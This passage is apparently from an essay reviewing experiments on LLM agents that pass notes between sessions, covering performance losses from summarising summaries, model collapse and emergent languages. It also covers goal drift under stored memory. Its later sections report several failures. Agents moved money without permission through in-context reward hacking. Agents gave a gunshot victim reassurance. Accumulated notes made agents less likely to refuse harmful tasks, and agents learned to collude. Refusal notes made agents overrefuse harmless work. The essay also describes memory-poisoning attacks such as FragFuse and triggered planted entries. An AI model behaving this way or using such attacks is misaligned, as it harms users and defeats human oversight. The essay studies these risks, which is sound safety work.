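| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 3.9 |
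| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 3.0 |

With every model, the chain met the first condition by doing better than an agent with no information, but failed the second by doing worse than the single agent. Eight generations of the chain did as well as one agent did in two and a half to four lives.

The size of the loss depended on how long a world took to understand. GPT-6.1 Sol's chains lost almost nothing in the 13 worlds that the single agent solved within two lives. They lost 0.62 points in the 20 worlds it solved in its third or fourth life, and 1.01 in the rest. An agent that understands the rules after one life can write them down, but one that doesn't may not know which observations will matter later, so it leaves out some that the next agent needs. Stronger models had this problem too, but in harder worlds.

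Two more chains helped to locate the loss. In one, each agent could read the complete record of all earlier lives. In the other, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but its predecessor had been able to consult the complete record when writing it. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol's chains lost the most, the single agent scored 4.24, the agents with the full record 4.29, those with notes written from the record 3.47, and those in the ordinary chain 1.65. The loss of 2.59 points therefore breaks down as

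2.59 = −0.05 (changing agents) + 0.82 (summarising once) + 1.82 (summarising summaries).

On this breakdown, about 70% of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. That figure is probably too high, because picking the worlds with the largest losses also picks those where the ordinary chain did badly by chance. Across all 56 worlds, letting the writer see the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 60%.

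The notes themselves show how the chain fell behind. If one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time. If a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. If we ignore false statements, which were rare, the share of correct facts should level off where gains equal losses:

0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11) = 56%.

The actual share stopped growing at about 50% after the fifth life, though the chains' scores kept rising slowly until the eighth.

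Liu also tried better instructions, such as asking for a list of what the agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open, but they made little difference. Longer notes helped a lot. With 1,500 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol's chain scored 3.83 on the ten hardest-hit worlds, closing 84% of the gap with the single agent. Claude Code can load far more than 300 characters of notes, but there is also far more to record in a real project than in these worlds.

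One result in this study does meet the second condition. On the ten worlds where GPT-6 Astra's chains lost the most, its fresh agents, given the complete record, scored 0.49 points higher than the single agent whose experience that record covered. The 95% interval is 0.01 to 1.00, so the effect could easily be small. It also came from passing on the complete record instead of a note.

### How repeated copying changes a message

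Even careful learners can lose accurate information if they learn only from one another. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) describe a 2007 proof of this by Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish for iterated learning, in which each learner's output is the next learner's evidence. If the learners update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, their outputs eventually reflect what they believed before they saw any evidence.

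Suppose some tests fail because Redis isn't running, and the first agent in a chain knows this. The other agents start out thinking there is a 20% chance that Redis is the cause and an 80% chance that it's a faulty package. Each receives a one-word message naming the cause, which is wrong 10% of the time. An agent that reads "Redis" should now give Redis a probability of

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

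If each agent then picks a cause at random, weighted by these probabilities, and passes it on, the second agent names Redis 63% of the time. The third names it 43% of the time and the sixth 23%, close to the original 20%. By then the chain has lost nearly all of the first agent's information, even though every agent reasoned correctly.

None of these agents can run the tests itself. In Liu's chains, each agent also played a life of its own, which probably helped keep false statements rare (about 6% of facts in GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes). A chain of agents that only summarise should drift more.

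Something similar, known as model collapse, happens when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. Guo and colleagues ran ten generations of this training with two models of about 7 billion weights each. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, which the researchers used to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model. Only the text passed from one generation to the next, although the models learned from it through weight updates.

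Rare forms disappeared first. In one model, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Irregular verbs became regular, starting with the uncommon ones, so "wrung" became "wringed" while "went" was still in use. A memory file might lose unusual but important exceptions in the same way, though this experiment didn't test notes.

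Selecting which passages were passed on slowed the damage. Without selection, a measure of how systematically sentence structure reflected meaning started at 0.41, rose briefly to 0.47 and fell to 0.31 by the tenth generation. Discarding a random 30% of the passages made almost no difference, but discarding the 30% whose meaning a reader was least able to recover in tests kept the measure at 0.48. This supports Byrnes's view that passing ideas on isn't enough without selection. The model judging the passages was larger than the ones writing them, but the effect also appeared with a judge from a different model family.

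### Languages that newcomers can learn

Agents can also inherit conventions, and these don't have to come from their training. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents treated a cube-shaped alien. One could see the symptoms and give treatment, while the other had the manual. In the strict version, they could exchange only 150 characters per round, which is too few for ordinary English. Between rounds, some pairs could discuss at any length what had gone wrong.

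Strong models that had these discussions often invented compact languages. One pair of GPT-5.4 agents used "@L12gA" to mean a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting on the left. Agents could often understand combinations that neither had used before, which shows that the languages had some grammar. Two weaker open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, kept using something like English and never succeeded under the strict limit.

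After 14 rounds, a newcomer replaced the agent treating the alien. The newcomer could see up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions in which the original pair had agreed what the symbols meant. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and sometimes asked what a symbol meant. Llama could partly learn languages that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had invented, although its average success was far lower than stronger newcomers'. A model can therefore learn a useful convention it couldn't have invented, much as people learn algebra they couldn't have invented.

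Some languages were easier to pass on than others. One GPT-5.4 pair had a success rate of 84.8% when it carried on unchanged and 97% with a newcomer. For one Opus 4.7 pair, the rate was 93.9% unchanged and 54.5% with a newcomer. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* that small neural agents learn a language more easily when its speakers agree more closely on which symbols to use.

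Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients of cumulative culture. That seems fair, but the experiment doesn't properly test either condition. Seeing earlier rounds helped newcomers, which is part of the first condition. But the researchers replaced an agent only once, so they couldn't see whether a language would keep improving across generations. They also didn't compare a chain with a lone learner. A shorter code helps agents work within a character limit and might let them accomplish much more in the same space, but they don't learn anything new about treating aliens from it.

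### Saved answers that also train the models

Weight updates can build on shared text too. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), four small models with 1 to 4 billion weights solve mathematics problems separately and check one another's answers. A solution enters a shared memory only if all the other models accept it. They also rank the accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity. Once the memory has gained 1,024 solutions, every model trains on them, and the cycle repeats with harder or easier problems depending on how well the group is doing.

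The models' average scores on four benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points.

| Version | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Original models | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without training on saved answers | 45.5 |
| Without checking by the other models | 37.8 |

Without checking, the models ended up worse than they started because they trained on one another's mistakes. Removing training cut the gain from 13.3 points to 4. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for combining shared text with gradient descent than for learning without changing the weights.

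Scores rose over the rounds because of what the group had saved. This comes close to meeting the first condition, but the same four models took part throughout, so no new model inherited what was saved. The full system beat the best method for training a model alone by 2.9 to 6.5 points. But the group uses extra computation because three other models check every answer. Unless the lone learner got as many attempts and checks, its lower score doesn't show whether the second condition is met. Zhuang chose mathematics partly because its answers are clearly right or wrong, and checking by other models would be less reliable for business advice.

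### Do language models have a culture of their own?

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models lacked a culture of their own. He also complained that you couldn't tell an agent something and expect it to remember.

Note-taking has made his complaint about memory partly out of date, but his remark about culture has held up better. Experiments since then have shown that language models can invent conventions, teach them to newcomers, and get further with a predecessor's note than without one. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had exchanged messages with one another at scale. These are all forms of transmission, which people had long before they had cities. None of these experiments has shown a chain of language models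 using its notes to outperform a single model given the same number of attempts.

Liu's chains were at a disadvantage compared with most human communities because each agent received one note from one predecessor, whether the note was good or bad. In Henrich's model, people copy the best of many. Cook's agents, which came closest to meeting both conditions, also learned from the best of a group. If a hundred language-model agents attempted each world at once and passed on only the most useful note, they might well beat a single agent that had played eight lives, but a fair comparison would allow that agent 800 lives.

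If 800 lives don't fit in an agent's context window, it would have to summarise the earlier ones and continue from the summary. In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, summarising summaries lowered performance a great deal, while changing agents had almost no effect. A single agent that works for long enough would therefore face the same problem as a chain.

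## Do goals set in training persist when later learning is stored in text?

Inherited notes may change agents' goals as well as their performance. Human culture had a similar effect. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but culture later gave people reliable contraception.

### Does culture stay on a leash?

Biologists were debating how far culture can lead people away from spreading their genes long before anyone asked a similar question about AI. In *On Human Nature* (1978), E. O. Wilson wrote that "the genes hold culture on a leash." He thought the leash was very long, but that people's values would eventually be limited by their effects on the gene pool. On this view, a custom that stops its followers from having children should eventually die out, because they leave few children to carry it on.

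Boyd and Richerson explained in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) how such a custom could spread anyway. Genes come only from parents, but people also learn from teachers, employers and neighbours. Someone who postpones having children to study for longer is more likely to get a job where they influence other people's children.

Suppose people who prefer small families have 20% fewer children than average but are twice as likely to become teachers. If children get half of their attitudes to family size from parents and half from teachers, a rare preference for small families becomes 40% more common each generation, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.4. The preference spreads as long as teachers supply more than a sixth of the influence.

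Falling birth rates are the obvious test case. Byrnes notes that most countries are now well below the roughly 2.1 births per woman that keep a population steady. Many are rich enough for parents to raise far more surviving children than their ancestors could. This fits Boyd and Richerson's account well, but it doesn't refute Wilson, because selection hasn't had long to respond. If one person in a hundred inherited a disposition that led to 20% more children, it would take about 25 generations, or 500 years, for half the population to have it. Birth rates in most of Europe began their long fall less than 200 years ago.

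AI developers can react much faster than natural selection. If they notice that a model's behaviour departs from what they wanted, they can retrain it within months.

### Why goals might not keep up with capabilities

Soares and Yudkowsky draw the general lesson from contraception that capabilities generalise further than alignment. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that a system's false beliefs lead to failed predictions and plans, so training keeps correcting them. He and Soares both argue that the habits of thought that survive this correction should work in new fields too.

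Goals get no such correction if they lead to the same behaviour during training. A coding agent whose goal is working software and one whose goal is passing tests will behave alike as long as the tests are good, so training can't favour one over the other. They will act differently once they find a way to pass the tests without fixing the software. Similarly, the drives of human ancestors led them to reproduce, though none of them cared about fitness itself.

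Byrnes adds that people created the new circumstances themselves. Science and technology gave them options that hadn't existed when their drives evolved, and each invention made more inventions possible. He points out that if people explicitly wanted to maximise their genetic fitness, men would offer their life savings to become sperm donors.

According to Byrnes, Beren Millidge and Pope instead think alignment generalises further than capabilities. He gives the example that he is firmly against making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. If an AI could learn preferences like this from people, those preferences would already cover abilities that neither the AI nor people have yet. Byrnes thinks the disagreement depends on whether the AI's motivation would survive repeated changes in its ideas and options, and on whether people would keep supervising it during those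 changes.

### Replies from Pope and Cannell

Pope thinks the contraception example compares the wrong things. In machine learning, misgeneralisation means that a system trained in one environment behaves badly in another. But each modern person is a new learner whose brain started adjusting to modern rewards and experiences at birth, not someone trained on the African savannah and then moved to a city. On Pope's account, ancestral and modern humans are two training runs with different data, so we can learn little from the difference in their behaviour about what one trained system will do in a new environment.

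He also points out that evolution gave brains drives that usually led to reproduction, rather than rewarding them for fitness directly, and then let them learn without supervision for a lifetime. Developers, by contrast, can score the behaviour they want and intervene while the system is learning.

This is a good objection to using contraception as evidence about ordinary training, but it is less reassuring about agents that take notes. An agent whose weights stay fixed is a trained system processing new inputs, which is the case Pope says human history does not illustrate. The agent also writes some of those inputs itself.

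Byrnes accepts much of Pope's criticism and rebuilds the argument around a fictional designer called Ev. Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago, giving it a learning algorithm and a set of drives, and tests it in Africa. The design works, so she leaves people alone until 2025. By then they still enjoy sweet food and sex, but they also make ice cream, take hormonal birth control and use Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them. Here a lifetime of learning corresponds to AI training, as Pope prefers, and the designer is still surprised. Byrnes agrees that continuous supervision, which Ev did not provide, would make a big difference.

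Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) disputes the premise that evolution failed. There are now more than 8 billion people, far more than any other ape has ever numbered. Byrnes summarises Cannell's view and a similar one from Katja Grace by saying that people haven't gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants might one day settle other planets. On this view, AI developers could be fairly satisfied if they did as well as evolution.

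Whether this counts as success depends on what evolution's goal is supposed to be. Selection within a species favours individuals who leave more descendants than others, so average relative fitness is the same whether the population is a million or 8 billion. Byrnes asks whether Ev would be pleased if people replaced their DNA with some artificial molecule. She might be if she cared only about passing on genetic information, but not if she cared about DNA itself. Nothing in her original design settles the question. AI developers do have intentions before they see the outcome, so they can't redefine success afterwards to match what their systems do.

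### How notes can change behaviour when the weights don't

Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) argues that a new belief can change what a goal means in practice. Suppose training has made an agent helpful and honest towards people, and the agent then stores the conclusion that AI systems are a kind of person. Its trained values haven't changed, but they now apply to AI systems too. Herd compares this to a child who learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

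It would be hard to block such beliefs without also blocking useful ones, because agents store conclusions in order to act on them. Herd acknowledged that his evidence was thin. He mentioned chatbots that had claimed to be self-aware and long conversations between models that had turned radical, but hadn't checked these reports closely. He also knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory. Products such as Claude Code now do this to some extent, which makes his proposal to test for changes in values more urgent.

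Beliefs can also build on earlier notes. For example, the coding agent's note that the slow tests are safe to skip could arise through a series of reasonable-looking edits. In one session, the agent writes that these tests rarely fail. In a later session, it concludes that it can skip them before small changes. In another, it no longer has the original evidence and drops the condition about small changes.

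Notes can also make a rare lapse permanent. If each session has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a harmful instruction into a shared file, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the first thousand sessions will do so. Every later session may then read that instruction, even though its own weights made it just as unlikely to write one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, described this kind of danger in a May 2025 post on the spread of misaligned values through long-term memory. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) reports a case from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which later participants neither corrected nor reported dangerous content, though one case doesn't show how common this is.

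Choosing which notes to keep can make the problem worse. The best selection methods keep whatever raises the agent's success on practice tasks. If skipping a safety check raises measured success, these methods will keep a note to skip it.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models selection of this kind. Every belief in the simulation has a true value, which may be positive or negative, and an alignment signal, which is how good it looks on a test. Models reproduce according to their test scores. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. When value and signal follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

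1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

If the test carries no information about true value (ρ = 0), a quarter of beliefs are deceptive at the start, and selection raised that share to about 35%. With a perfect test (ρ = 1), none are deceptive at the start. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner and had little effect on where it settled.

In another version of the simulation, beliefs came in benign, neutral and deceptive groups. The deceptive group supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, but about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive, partly because benign and deceptive beliefs score equally well and crowd out the neutral ones. But if the other two groups started out equal in size, removing every neutral belief would raise the deceptive group's share only to 18%. The 32% probably also includes some beliefs from the neutral group that meet the definition of deceptive, since neutral beliefs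 have an average value only slightly above zero. The simulation involved no language models, so it illustrates how selection can go wrong but doesn't show how often it does.

### Feedback alone can cause harm

Feedback can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent has no permanent memory. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote posts for Twitter, read which version had attracted more engagement, and tried to improve on it. Over successive rounds, the posts became more engaging and also more toxic.

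In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used simulated tools that sometimes returned errors. The models got better at completing their tasks despite the errors, but took more unsafe actions the more errors they tried to get around. One agent that lacked the money to pay a bill moved funds from another account without permission. Pan calls this in-context reward hacking, in which the agent pursues the goal it was given in words but violates unwritten limits.

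Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic posts didn't stop the problem. Within Anthropic's Claude 3 family, the problem was worse in larger models. The experiments separate the effect of feedback from any change in the weights, but they don't show how current models would behave, because the models tested are now old.

### Experiments with accumulated notes

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from their own work. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4% of the requests and produced working harmful code for 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4%, produced working harmful code for 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded for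 the remaining 25%.

They also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each included a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. One medical agent had a history of success with reassurance, so it told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the history, no model did so in any case, which shows that the histories caused the behavior. But the researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often agents would write misleading histories for themselves.

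A simulated customer-service agent wrote the text that stored its own learning. Its behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable for 50 rounds, then deteriorated suddenly at round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was a single simulation, but it shows how one incident can abruptly change later behaviour.

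Shao and colleagues found that updating weights also made models less safe. When two versions of a 7-billion-weight model trained on problems they had generated themselves, their safety scores declined gradually over 200 steps. Storing lessons in weights therefore doesn't prevent drift, though the drift was more gradual in these experiments.

### Is it the notes, or just a longer prompt?

Adding notes to a prompt makes it longer, and length alone can make a model behave worse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks, such as using ordinary websites, and the weights never changed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, both with the notes and with extra system instructions of the same length in their place.

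The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that agents carried out on BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser.

| Model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the notes must explain most of the increase. The change for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent. In a separate experiment with a fixed set of notes, the rate rose for all seven models on all three safety tests.

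Zhao and colleagues read through cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Usually the notes described how to do a task, and the agent followed the same steps when it should have refused. Showing GPT-4o more notes at a time made it less safe, even though every note was harmless.

In a minority of these failures, however, the notes mainly helped the agent format its actions correctly, so it could complete a harmful task it had previously failed. These aren't failures of goals, because formatting mistakes, not caution, had prevented the harm before. They made up 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks.

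Notes about refusing harmful requests limited the damage, even when the memory also contained notes about carrying them out. But agents with refusal notes also did worse on harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often. Stored notes can therefore make agents either more or less likely to carry out harmful requests.

### Habits that spread from easy tasks

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined whether a trained habit survives later experience. They trained small models to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, with either GRPO or DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers to others. The models lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. In each round, they solved a few easy problems, saw the results, and then tried hard ones.

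| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before | After five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, before | After five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The trained models started out ahead of the original one and finished slightly behind it. Han and colleagues describe this as a shift towards self-interested strategies, but the figures suggest that the GRPO model simply carried a habit of using the tool less over from easy problems to hard ones. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 points. By the fifth round, the model was saving about 0.2 points per hard problem by using the tool less, but losing 0.7 through lower accuracy.

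They also had eight agents play a game in which each decided whether to collude. Colluders gained 20% if enough others joined in and lost 20% if not, while everyone else broke even. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 35.7% of agents trained with GRPO not to collude. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done. Over three rounds, collusion increased when two or four colluders were enough and fell, often almost to zero, when six or eight were needed. Training changed how often the agents colluded at first, but whether collusion then rose or fell depended on which choice they had seen earn more.

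Training held up better in a third test, in which agents bargained over a number that some wanted to raise and others to lower. Models without special training increasingly abandoned their assigned side, but models trained with DPO to stick to their side did so for all six rounds. So the effects of training can persist through later experience, at least over a short period and for the specific behaviour it targets. None of these experiments ran for close to the months or years over which a deployed agent might accumulate notes.

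### What people can learn by reading the notes

People can read and change notes, an advantage that genes and weights lack. Nobody can delete the taste for sugar from a person's genome, and developers can rarely identify the weights that make a model careless. But a programmer who finds the line "slow tests are safe to skip" in a model's notes can delete it before the next session.

Deleting a note also removes its effect completely, provided no other agent has copied it and developers haven't trained it into the weights, because an agent without its notes is just the original model. Changes to the weights are harder to undo. When Shao and colleagues gave safety training to a model that had become less safe, its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before the decline.

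Changing how an agent uses its notes can also help, but less than deleting them. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, reversing a little over a quarter of the earlier drop.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the problem, and reading the notes often won't reveal it. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe with notes that a reviewer would have approved individually. A note on how to fill in a web form is harmless until the agent uses it on a form it should have refused to submit. Shao and colleagues describe a similar problem with a stored tool that an agent had built to remove names and phone numbers from customer records. The agent then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

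A summary can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of agents that work on long tasks, explains that the goal of preserving useful information gives a summarizer no reason to keep a safety rule that hasn't come up yet. If a programmer tells the coding agent never to touch the live database, and the next fifty steps don't involve it, the rule may vanish from the summary. Everything that remains is true, so only a reader who knew the rule could notice that it was missing.

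Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes FragFuse, an attack that spreads prohibited content over several memory entries, which the agent later combines. In other attacks, a planted entry takes effect only when a particular trigger causes the agent to retrieve it. A person reading the whole file might not know which entries the agent will see together.

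Comparing the notes with a trusted record would catch some omissions. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the distance between numerical representations of the current memory and a reference record. This could reveal large changes, but losing the word "never" from one instruction might hardly affect the distance.

There may also be too much text for people to read. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens about each produces roughly 7,500 words, or half an hour's reading. A thousand such agents would produce 500 hours of reading a day. Another AI system could read the notes, but it would have the same difficulty with those that are harmless on their own, and agents sometimes invent shorthand that outsiders can't follow.

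Testing an agent's behaviour is often more informative than reading its notes. Developers can give the agent harmful requests with and without its notes and compare how often it refuses, which is how Zhao and colleagues found the problem. Small changes take many tests to detect. Developers would need about 1,000 tasks in each condition to reliably distinguish an agent that carries out 17% of harmful tasks from one that carries out 22%. They would also have to keep testing as the notes changed, because the customer-service agent showed no warning signs in its first 50 rounds.
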